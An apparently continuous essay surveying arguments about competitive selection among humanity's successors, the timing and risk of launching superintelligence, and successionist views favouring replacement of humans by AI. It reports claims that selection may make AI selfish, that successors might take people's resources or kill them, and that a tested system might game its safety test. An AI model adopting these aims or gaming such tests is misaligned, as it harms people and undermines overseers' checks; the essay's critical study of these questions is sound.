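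This future assumes that minds can run as software, that engineers can split them into modules and connect these through standard interfaces, and that collections of specialised modules would outperform whole minds. Bostrom allowed that the most efficient bundle of abilities might turn out to be roughly human-like, but he saw no reason to count on it. The scenario also makes the philosophical assumption that neither the modules nor the network they form is conscious, which nobody knows how to test.

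In the second future, beings stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Bostrom pointed out that humour, dancing, art and sport were presumably adaptive for our ancestors. Some may have worked as displays. Good dancing is hard to fake, so it shows potential mates and allies that the dancer is healthy. If later beings can check each other's abilities directly, they no longer need to dance, and those who give it up can spend the time on something else. Bostrom imagined a world of non-stop drudgery aimed at tiny improvements in output.

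The second future needs less exotic technology than the first, since it could happen to beings with whole minds. But it requires enjoyment to be a net disadvantage. Human workers who never rest or play tend to do worse, so these beings would have to learn, recover and stay motivated without pleasure.

Bostrom called agents that pursue what is valuable "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing, and contrasted them with agents that only maximise fitness. The two kinds may behave identically as long as flourishing increases fitness. When it no longer does, eudaemonic agents still pursue some of it and accept lower fitness, like the music-lovers with their 1.00 offspring. This loss becomes serious only if the difference is heritable, competition lasts for many generations, and nobody can change the rules. Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, a single top authority that could change them.

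### Who leads a frontier

Bostrom did not say how strong the competition would be. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) had already analysed a case where it would be about as strong as physics allows. He asked which colonisers would lead an expansion through space. In his model, colonisers send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, and each seed that arrives grows into a colony that uses local resources to launch more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because property rights in unsettled places would be very hard to enforce against ships travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light.

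Hanson calculated how many new colonies each colony can expect to found. At the very front, where every oasis is still free, this number is the resources available for launching seeds, divided by the resources each seed requires and by the number of seeds needed for one to survive the trip. Suppose colonies at the front launch 1,000 seeds each and one in 500 survives, so each colony founds two more. Some colonies could launch sooner or fly further, so that only one seed in 1,000 survives, and still replace themselves while gaining ground. Their descendants would become the new front. This continues until each colony founds exactly one other, when growth at the oases exactly balances death between them. Colonists who use any resources for a purpose other than speed then fall behind.

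Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Once their seeds had left a star, colonists at the front would have no further use for it, so they would ignore any long-term damage they did there.

Hanson's model requires colonists who differ in their goals, pass those goals on and compete without coordination for a very long time. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) gave at least a 5% chance that similar assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. If a stable central government kept all the colonists alike throughout that time, their shared preferences, rather than competition, would set the pace of colonization.

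The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations, while colonisation by very long voyages would involve only a few. In the earlier example, the music-lovers still made up 38% of the population after ten generations.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) raises a different doubt. Extra resources bring less and less benefit, so a rich civilisation may have no reason to colonise a whole galaxy. That could well be true of most civilisations, but it only slightly weakens Hanson's argument, because if even one lineage wants to keep expanding, it will make up the frontier.

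Hanson himself identifies a more serious limitation. Most settled space would eventually lie far behind the front, and he concludes in his 2008 chapter that selection there would be weak. A few colonists could stay at an oasis after its seeds had left, develop it, and hold it against invaders, because conquering it would take more resources than it was worth. How they lived would depend on tendencies that the race had hardly affected. So even if racers dominated the front, people could live quite differently in the much larger region behind it.

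### Copying the winners

Good values are a disadvantage only if they change how a civilisation behaves during the competition. A civilisation that wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives could race like everyone else and create those lives afterwards. Its ships would have to carry extra instructions. If these slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, they would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years, which is trivial compared with the effects of accidents along the way.

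The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use, and so have no built-in disadvantage. In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) says he thinks it may well be false. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies to choose from, and one that protects frail humans has a weakness that others lack. The most competitive strategy might also cause so much suffering that a good agent would rather lose.

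His main worry is about "locusts", which value growth and resource consumption for their own sake. A locust will burn a galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one, which someone who wants to use that galaxy later won't do.

Carlsmith distinguishes locusts, which like burning resources, from rivals in an ordinary wasteful race. In an arms race, both sides would rather have fewer weapons, so a treaty they could trust would help them both. Nobody can make such a deal with locusts, because they don't want to stop. Hanson's wildfire could be either. If the colonists at the front burn resources only because their rivals do, they have a reason to agree to stop. But if generations of selection have left only colonists who love the race itself, no agreement would appeal to them.

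Christiano has nonetheless argued that the future will probably be good, partly because of how he expects people with long-term values to fare. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges all three of his premises and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. Patience does seem to be an advantage in a long contest, since unconsumed resources can be invested. But patient agents aren't necessarily kind, and locust-like species that enjoy growth can be patient too.

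### Life under hard competition

Even a world of locusts might contain something of value. Carlsmith points out that the locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, competition couldn't remove consciousness without also removing useful abilities. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and doubts that the locusts would be nice to the weak. On balance, he thinks completely unrestrained competition could plausibly be "really, really bad".

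Hanson is more relaxed. He expects life at the frontier to be as hard as the lives of most wild animals, and of most humans who have lived at subsistence level, but he writes that colonists could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in it. He asserts this more than he argues for it. The comparison with poor humans gives his claim some support, since most people in history were poor and it would be rash to conclude that their lives weren't worth living. The comparison with wild animals is less comforting, because only one of the seeds from each oasis at Hanson's frontier survives to found a colony. The loss of the others on the way matters far more if seeds carry minds than if they carry only the information for building minds.

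In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), a reposted excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against judging how constant work would feel by imagining ourselves in the worker's place. Most of us would be miserable if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again, but an uploaded worker might not be. If employers could adjust their workers' feelings, competition would favour whichever feelings produced the most work, which might be enthusiasm, dread or none at all. The argument for Bostrom's joyless future assumes that joy is inefficient, and there is little evidence about that for minds unlike ours.

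### How selection produced altruism

Whatever may happen to joy, competition has already produced animals that help others at a cost to themselves. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how this could happen. A tendency to help spreads when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so giving up one offspring pays if a brother or sister gains more than two. For first cousins it is one eighth, and the cousin must gain more than eight. A worker honeybee normally has no offspring of her own and may die defending the hive, which can pay in Hamilton's sense because she is helping her mother raise her siblings.

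Hamilton's rule follows from the Price equation. Let z be 1 for individuals who help their partner and 0 for those who don't. Helping lowers an individual's fitness by c, and having a helpful partner raises it by b. The covariance between z and fitness is then (rb − c) times the variance of z, so it is positive exactly when rb is greater than c. Here r measures how much more likely helpers are than non-helpers to have a partner who also helps. The most common reason for this pattern is that partners are related, but the rule holds whatever the reason.

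Group structure can have the same effect. Suppose one group has 80 altruists and 20 selfish members, and another has 20 altruists and 80 selfish members. Each member's fitness is 1 plus the proportion of altruists in the group, minus 0.1 for altruists. After one generation the first group has 136 altruists and 36 selfish members, and the second has 22 and 96. The altruists' share has fallen in both groups, but their share of the total has risen from 50% to 54%, because the group with more altruists grew faster. If the groups stay separate for long, selfish members take over each one. For altruists to keep gaining, the groups must break up and form new ones that differ again, with altruists tending to end up together.

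Concern for others can be unselfish even if it evolved because it spread the helper's own genes, since the reason a feeling evolved is different from what the feeling is about. A mother who runs into a burning house is trying to save her child, and most mothers in history had never heard of genes. In Heylighen's terms, her love is a stand-in for fitness. People also love adopted children who share none of their recent ancestry. Selection can therefore produce real concern for others, at least where such concern takes few resources and reliably leads to useful behaviour.

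Concern for others may not extend very far. If groups compete for land, those whose members are loyal to each other and ruthless to outsiders may do best. Evolution could therefore produce a successor species that is devoted to its own members but indifferent to humans.

### Cooperation between unlike kinds

A successor that doesn't descend from humans would probably share none of the helping traits that relatives have in common. With relatedness (r) at zero, Hamilton's rule reduces to 0 > c, so kin selection would never favour helping humans when doing so lowers the helper's own fitness.

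It could still spread through reciprocity, which Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 as an explanation for altruism between unrelated animals. In 1981, Robert Axelrod and Hamilton worked out the conditions. If the giver of each favour loses c and the receiver gains b, a strategy of helping those who helped last time can resist cheats when the chance of another meeting is greater than c/b. If the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 5, that chance must be above 20%.

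The two parties needn't belong to the same species. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, which could swallow them but mostly don't. Soybeans feed bacteria in their roots in exchange for nitrogen, and they reduce the oxygen supply to root nodules that don't provide it. Such arrangements are most likely to last when each side provides something the other can't get more easily elsewhere, the two deal with each other repeatedly, and each can punish or abandon a cheat. It also helps if one side has more than it needs. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* includes models in which diminishing returns favour the evolution of cooperation and fairness. When someone with a full pantry gives a loaf of bread to someone who is starving, c is small and b is large.

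But reciprocity offers little protection to a party with nothing to trade. Samuel Butler expected machines to treat us well, but on this reasoning they would stop once they could repair each other. Something similar happened to the horses he compared us to. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and 3 million in 1960, by which time cars and tractors had taken over most of their work. For partly similar reasons, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expects selection to make AI systems selfish.

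Some kindness between species brings the giver no benefit. People feed stray cats and rescue stranded whales, presumably because other animals also trigger feelings that evolved to protect children and friends. A successor might have similar feelings for us. But if acting on them made it less likely to survive or reproduce, selection would work against those feelings, and they would last only if copying errors, upbringing or persuasion kept renewing them.

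### From "it survived" to "it is better"

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", thought that evolution and moral improvement went together. In *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857) he argued that everything from the solar system to human society develops from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he held that more evolved conduct is better conduct. His optimism depended partly on the idea that children inherit habits their parents acquired, so that each generation that practised cooperation would have children who were naturally better at it. Biologists later abandoned this idea as a general account of heredity, and without it Spencer had much less reason to expect evolution to make people kinder.

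T. H. Huxley argued in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that behaving well usually means doing the opposite of what wins the struggle for existence, because it requires restraining oneself and helping those who would otherwise not survive. In an introduction he added the next year, he compared society to a garden, which survives only while the gardener keeps out the weeds.

The philosopher John Dewey pointed out in 1898 that gardeners are products of nature too. If selection gave humans their sympathy, it can't be wholly opposed to ethics. Huxley had partly conceded this, but his comparison of the thief and the philanthropist still holds, because knowing how both evolved doesn't tell us which to prefer.

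G. E. Moore made a more general objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "better" simply meant "more evolved", it would be pointless to ask whether a more evolved being is better, just as it is pointless to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the question isn't pointless, so the two don't mean the same thing. Moore accused Spencer of passing from "more evolved" to "better", or at least of failing to distinguish them.

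Later philosophers found a gap in Moore's argument. People once had good reason to ask whether water is H₂O, and it is, so goodness might also be a natural property even though "good" and the name of that property differ in meaning. This doesn't help Spencer much, because someone who thinks the property is fitness has to explain why a virus that spreads quickly isn't admirable.

A more sophisticated defender of evolutionary progress would drop the definition and appeal to evidence. They would judge beings by an independent standard, such as peacefulness, and argue that selection tends to favour the better ones. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations don't survive long after they develop apocalyptic weapons. Those that last long enough to colonise the galaxy would then be the least likely to conquer it. Another astronomer,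 Michael Papagiannis, expected that limits to growth would leave a galaxy of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

Moore's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because the argument never claims that surviving makes a civilisation good. Huxley's prediction that a cooling Earth would favour lichens doesn't refute it either, since the argument concerns only civilisations with advanced weapons. The argument may still be wrong. Self-destruction weeds out civilisations that fight among themselves, but a tyranny that had crushed all opposition at home might survive just as well and treat its neighbours badly. And once the survivors began to spread, Hanson's race would start, and speed would decide who led it. The covariance between peacefulness and fitness could therefore be positive while nuclear war was the main danger, then turn negative once civilisations were competing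 for unclaimed stars.

Carlsmith describes a general concern that two things that usually occur together can stop doing so when intense competition rewards only one of them. Human history can't settle whether this would happen to goodness and power, because neither people nor their rivals have yet faced competition as intense as the race Hanson describes.

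## Is it acceptable to let the process run and take the risk?

Nobody knows whether unrestrained competition would produce successors worth having, so leaving the matter to selection is a gamble with unknown odds. The gamble would hardly be urgent if the successor were a new human species, which would probably take many thousands of years to evolve. Artificial successors could come much sooner. Companies and states are competing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, and most recent writing about the gamble is about whether they should continue.

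### Reasons to accept the gamble

One defence of letting the process run is that it produced us, along with human sympathy and music, though the Neanderthals, whom we succeeded, might have judged that outcome differently. Bostrom rejected this Panglossian view, arguing that past progress may have been luck.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Cyanobacteria and horseshoe crabs have lasted hundreds of millions of years or more without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* already faces dangers of its own making after about 300,000 years. Klotz suggests that general intelligence itself may be the hazard, in which case even a well-aligned AI would inherit it. The comparison is lopsided because it sets one young species against some of the longest-lasting groups of organisms, and most species without general intelligence have gone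 extinct.

Refusing the gamble also has risks. Natural extinction is a weak reason to hurry, since at the typical rate for mammals a century's delay adds only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. Nuclear and biological weapons are a better reason. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction, partly because he hopes AI would protect us from other threats. That trade makes sense only if AI removes more danger than it adds. For example, a 2% risk from AI would be worth taking if AI eliminated other threats that had a 3% chance of killing everyone, but not if their chance was only 1%.

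Another argument is that the present generation has no special claim to the future, and so no right to insist that beings like us stay in charge. This may be true, but then it also has no right to risk the future on a race. The argument also fits badly with the most popular reason for haste, which is that people alive now would benefit.

### A percentage point against ten million years

Advanced technology might one day support vast numbers of happy people around other stars. If so, every year of delay loses lives that could have been lived. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a region of about 10^13 stars that includes our galaxy. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, the region could hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can run as software,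 the loss is about 10^29 potential lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this seems to be an argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human decisions could plausibly change the date of colonisation by only years or decades. If the future would last a billion equally valuable years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth 1% of those years, or ten million, which would make up for a delay of the same length. Since the future could last several billion years, Bostrom put the acceptable delay at over ten million years.

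The risk he had in mind includes human extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically limit the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so an efficient economy with nobody conscious in it would count as a catastrophe. The total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, therefore favours a very long wait if waiting even slightly improves the chance of good successors.

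Several assumptions support this result, and the verdict changes when they do:

- **A long future.** If civilisation could expect to last only a million years, like a typical mammal species, one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10,000 years.
- **No discounting.** If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year. Bostrom noted that his conclusion could survive some discounting, but it would have to be extremely slight to leave his ten million years intact.
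- **Lives worth living.** If future lives would be miserable on average, making colonisation more likely would do harm. Bostrom thought that any civilisation able to colonise the supercluster could also make life at least minimally good. But Hanson's racing colonists might have that ability and never use it.

Even on the total view, waiting forever would be a mistake, because something else might destroy civilisation first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching advanced AI against these other dangers. In a simple version of the trade-off, safety research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research would reduce the AI risk by more than that year's chance of extinction from other causes.

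If the AI risk starts at 10% and other causes have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity each year, it is best to wait about 88 years, by which time the AI risk has fallen to about one in 100,000. If the yearly chance from other causes is instead one in a thousand, the best wait falls to about 22 years and the acceptable AI risk rises to just under 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to accept more.

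On this scale, a total utilitarian counts the suffering that hard competition causes along the way but gives it little weight, because a few terrible centuries hardly matter next to a billion good years. Anyone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice people for the sake of beings who may never exist will reject this calculation. But stopping the process could also cause suffering if it required a harsh government.

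### Counting only people alive now

A person-affecting view gives no weight to creating extra happy people, and holds that extinction is bad because of what it does to those it kills. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view would have to balance safety against speed, since people alive now might die before the benefits arrived. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out this balance in detail.

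He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

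(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

But people could also launch later, after more safety research. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch, and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

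or zero if this comes out negative. The reasoning behind the formula is simple. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die during that year who might have been saved. It is worth waiting as long as the first effect is larger.

The answer depends on the starting risk, which nobody can measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who gave 10 to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". It also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he was "kind of 50-50" on whether humanity would find a good way forward. Neither man was estimating quite what the formula needs,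 but their figures give a sense of the range:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 10% a year, with today's actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years | 4 years |
| 25% | Launch now | 2.8 years | 2.9 years | 13 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 19 years |

Slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves so little, and very fast progress allows one because the work is soon done. (One published entry in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* seems to be a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, where the formula gives about 31.)

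The last column corrects an apparent weakness in the model. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. But he also says 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so about a third as many people would die during a delay of a few years as the model assumes. With the actual rate, the best wait at a 10% risk rises from zero to about four years. The corrected waits are slightly too long, because death rates would rise as today's population aged.

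The now-or-never limit also falls, from 97% to 44%, if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. Risk aversion has a smaller effect. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics of how much less people value extra years as their lives get longer, and applying it to the now-or-never choice lowers the limit from 97% to about 93%.

The limit on acceptable risk falls much further for someone who thinks a life is complete at about seventy and that later years add almost nothing. Suppose a 30-year-old already expects to live 37 of the 40 years before she turns seventy. Even if superintelligence guaranteed all 40, she should accept a risk of at most 7.5%. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it, arguing that people confuse being old with being ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up no more than one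 month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would value a thousand more years.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone. If only length of life matters, she loses almost nothing by waiting another year, so she should wait as long as the risk is falling. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with about five years to live should accept an immediate launch at any risk up to about 65%. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

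The largest omission is future people. Bostrom says he left them for later work, but Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that publishing this half of the analysis first is itself a choice, and that policymakers might act on it. Häggström adds that many people care about future generations, even if a person-affecting view leaves them out. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's suggests treating the person-affecting view as one caucus in a "moral parliament". People alive now would keep some influence in such a parliament if each view had a fixed share of the votes, but if it simply added up the value that each view assigned, the interests of trillions of future people would decide every question.

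### Imposing the risk on everyone

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. But a surgeon operates on one patient, who has usually agreed to it, while launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including healthy people who would rather wait. Häggström compares it to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Even that driver asks his passengers first. However, superintelligence might offer far more than the five minutes saved in this comparison.

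The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for risking everything without asking the people at risk. Before the test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, though their report called for more work. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people who decided to go ahead with the test weren't certain of that.

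People also impose risks on each other in ordinary life without asking. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that anyone who drives to work might run somebody over, and anyone who chats with a friend might pass on the flu. A rule against ever endangering others would forbid almost everything. So whether a risk is acceptable must depend on its size and on what people get in return.

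Judging the risk only by expected deaths gives an odd answer. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. That sounds like far too many for the sake of a commercial product, but about as many people die of ordinary causes every 70 minutes. If the gamble ended all ordinary deaths even two hours sooner, it would save lives on average. By the same calculation, the expected deaths from a 10% chance of extinction equal about 13 years of ordinary deaths.

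But counting expected deaths leaves out most of what makes ordinary risks acceptable. Pedestrians accept some danger from cars partly because they also benefit from roads, and because the law requires licences and punishes recklessness. When a crash kills someone, others can compensate the family and make the road safer, but after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate and no chance to try again. *The Paradox of Doom (2025)* adds that people can partly offset their own mortality by having children, which doesn't work if the children die as well.

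A 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of one person in ten have the same expected number of deaths, but they aren't equivalent. In the second case, more than seven billion people would be left to mourn, rebuild and have children. On the total view, the extinction risk is far worse. In Bostrom's model for existing people, the two are equal because the model counts only years of life.

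Small risks also accumulate. If every new AI model had a 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. This assumes the risks are independent. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a particular training method is safe, each harmless release is some evidence that the next will be harmless too. That evidence is weaker if the next model is much more capable.

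Häggström acknowledges that giving everyone a veto over such a risk would block nearly every large project, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority can't consent on behalf of those who vote no or people not yet born, but its approval would be a far better mandate than that of a few company boards. Requiring consent only for action also favours the status quo, even though a dying patient who would gladly take the gamble never agreed to wait. Putting the burden on those who want to launch is justified only if killing people is worse than failing to save them. Most people believe it is, but neither of the calculations takes this into account.

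### When waiting keeps options open

A civilisation can launch later if it waits, but it cannot undo a failed launch. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, as long as people learn something in the meantime, act on it, and remain free to launch.

Bostrom's paper models this learning. It assumes that a new system's initial risk takes one of seven equally likely values, ranging from 1% to 99%. Researchers reduce the risk by a fifth and then run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The average estimate of that risk is 40% before the test, and it falls to 24% after a pass or rises to 64% after a fail. A single test can therefore change a sensible decision, provided that the system can't game the test and that whoever is in charge would stop after a fail.

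Waiting may also close options, and it closes all of them for the 170,000 people who die each day. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could do the same for everyone. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power might keep growing during the pause, making progress more sudden and dangerous once it ended. Governments might build a system of control to enforce the pause and never dismantle it. Or people who intend to launch might keep postponing because conditions never seem good enough.

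Whether to delay launching a superintelligence depends partly on how likely the delay is to become a permanent halt. Suppose the risk of extinction from launching is 20% today and would fall to 7% after ten years of research. Count a successful launch as 1, and both extinction and a permanent halt as 0. Launching now is worth 0.80 and launching in ten years is worth 0.93, so waiting is better unless the chance of a permanent halt exceeds 14%. If a world without superintelligence is worth half as much as a successful launch, the threshold rises to 30%. Someone who prefers a purely human future may not see a permanent halt as a loss.

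The same test applies to letting the process run. Once competing systems had spread widely and could copy themselves, people might be unable to recall them, and would then have no further choice about their successors. A pause that might become permanent is a risk worth taking if letting the process run is more likely to be irreversible and would lead to a worse outcome.

The danger of a permanent halt depends on the kind of pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a global treaty. It concedes that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule, but argues that racing ahead would be more dangerous. Bostrom worries that a tightly enforced treaty would leave nowhere for development to resume. He prefers to move quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pause briefly before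 deploying it so that researchers can study the actual system. The leading developer could do this alone by giving up some of its lead, and the pause would end naturally when a rival caught up. But he estimates that any lead today is only a few months, which may not be long enough.

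## Would it be wrong for humans to be replaced by something better?

Suppose humanity's successors turned out to be happier, wiser and kinder than humans. Would anything be lost if they took our place? Successionists, who want humans to accept or welcome replacement by artificial minds, think the loss would be small or outweighed. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), a short paper by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes one of the most careful cases for this view.

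### Shiller's argument

Shiller's argument has five premises:

1. Humans will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and unreasonable desires.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
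4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would produce more well-being by supporting artificial beings than by supporting humans.
5. Humanity could come to an end without much cost to the people alive at the time.

He concludes that once such beings are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave our resources to them. But he rules out force and suicide. Artificial children would replace biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He doesn't want to stop anyone from having biological children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only "the good and decent thing".

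Shiller assumes the first two premises but gives some reasons for them. If engineers can copy what neurons do, a machine with the right artificial neurons should act as we do, though he admits that it is debatable whether the machine would feel anything. Evolution shaped human bodies for survival rather than happiness, so he sees no reason why a designed mind would have to share failings such as aging and hating outsiders. This assumes that designers, not competition, would determine what the successors were like.

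The moral part of the argument rests mainly on the third premise. Most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own gain. But a different climate policy would change who met whom and when they had children, so within a century or two different people would exist. Those born into the damaged world would owe their existence to the policy that damaged it. If their lives were worth living, they couldn't say it had made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If the policy is wrong anyway, the reason seems to be that we could have had a future with better lives in it. Shiller argues that this is a reason to improve the future as well as to avoid spoiling it.

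One could answer that spoiling the future makes it worse than it was going to be, whereas declining to improve it leaves it as it was going to be. Shiller replies that there may be no default future to compare against when the whole shape of the future depends on the choice. He adds that almost every large policy helps some future people and hurts others, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. This second argument is weaker, because benefits can offset a policy's harms without creating a duty to provide benefits in the first place.

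The fourth premise is supposed to explain why humans would have to die out rather than share the planet. Suppose Earth could support either 10 billion humans with a well-being of 6 each or 20 billion artificial beings with a well-being of 9 each. The totals are 60 billion and 180 billion. But if 100 million humans stayed, using 1% of the resources, the total would fall only to 178.8 billion, or by 0.7%. So the argument supports making most future beings artificial much more strongly than it supports the extinction of the last humans. Shiller accepts something close to this. He considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, and replies that artificial beings could be more varied than we are. But he adds that small human communities could survive for diversity's sake, in which case humans wouldn't be extinct.

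Complete extinction might not be possible without force. Suppose 99% of people chose to have no children, and the other 1%, about 80 million people, kept having three per couple. If their descendants did the same and had enough land and food, the population would pass eight billion again after 12 generations, or about 360 years. The wish to have no children tends to die out because people who have it leave no descendants. Voluntary extinction would therefore require almost everyone to agree, and to keep agreeing for as long as any humans remained.

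Shiller also considers whether imperfection is part of what makes life good, since an achievement may mean more when we could have failed. He grants this, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. He notes that parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that financial stability will mean more to them later. If some limitations are good for people, designers could build them into artificial beings. He expects that improving humans would be harder than creating artificial beings, because our bodies didn't evolve to be easy to fix, and even perfected humans would need food and space.

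### Mind children

Other successionists talk less about well-being and more about parenthood. Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form", as quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), an essay that opposes the movement. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, made a similar comparison in 2025 when he asked the Wall Street Journal whether parents would want a button to turn off a child that did the wrong thing. He told Jacobin, for its article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that the light of human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

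The comparison with children supports some of what Sutton wants. Good parents don't try to control their grown-up children, and are usually glad if the children surpass them. But parents and the police do try to stop a child who is about to kill someone. Children also continue a family instead of displacing it, and most people alive have had no part in making the machines that Sutton regards as humanity's offspring. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher draws a more modest conclusion from the same idea. He argues that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This gives us a reason to create them, but doesn't show that humans should dwindle.

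Sutton's interview appeared in an essay by David A. Price, who called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore describes the essay and some of the people in it, including Larry Page and the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella. Page made his remark about digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015. Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor" to humankind and has held a symposium under that name.

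Nobody seems to have counted the successionists. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Price that few people hold such beliefs but that those who do "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* reports her similar impression that a small group does not care whether humans or AIs run things, or even prefers AIs. She calls their views "successionist-lite".

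The movement's opponents include some of the best-known people in AI. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to play dice with humanity's future and that he thought this should be a crime. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in May 2026 that his company wanted to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them".

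### Dwindling, descent and dispossession

Whether replacement would be wrong depends a great deal on how it happened. People might choose to have fewer children until few or no humans were left, as Shiller proposes. Or they might gradually change into descendants who no longer counted as human, for instance by editing genes or merging with machines. Nobody would have to die early in either case. But successors might kill people, or take the land, energy and food that people need.

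Most defences of succession cover only peaceful cases. Shiller's argument depends on succession doing little harm to existing people, so it can't justify killing them. Moravec's phrase "ourselves in more potent form" suggests gradual change, or at least something we could regard as a continuation of us. Children normally inherit after their parents have died, so comparing successors to offspring doesn't support a violent takeover either. Sutton seems willing to go further. He told Price it would be OK for humans to lose their place if we were really "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could".

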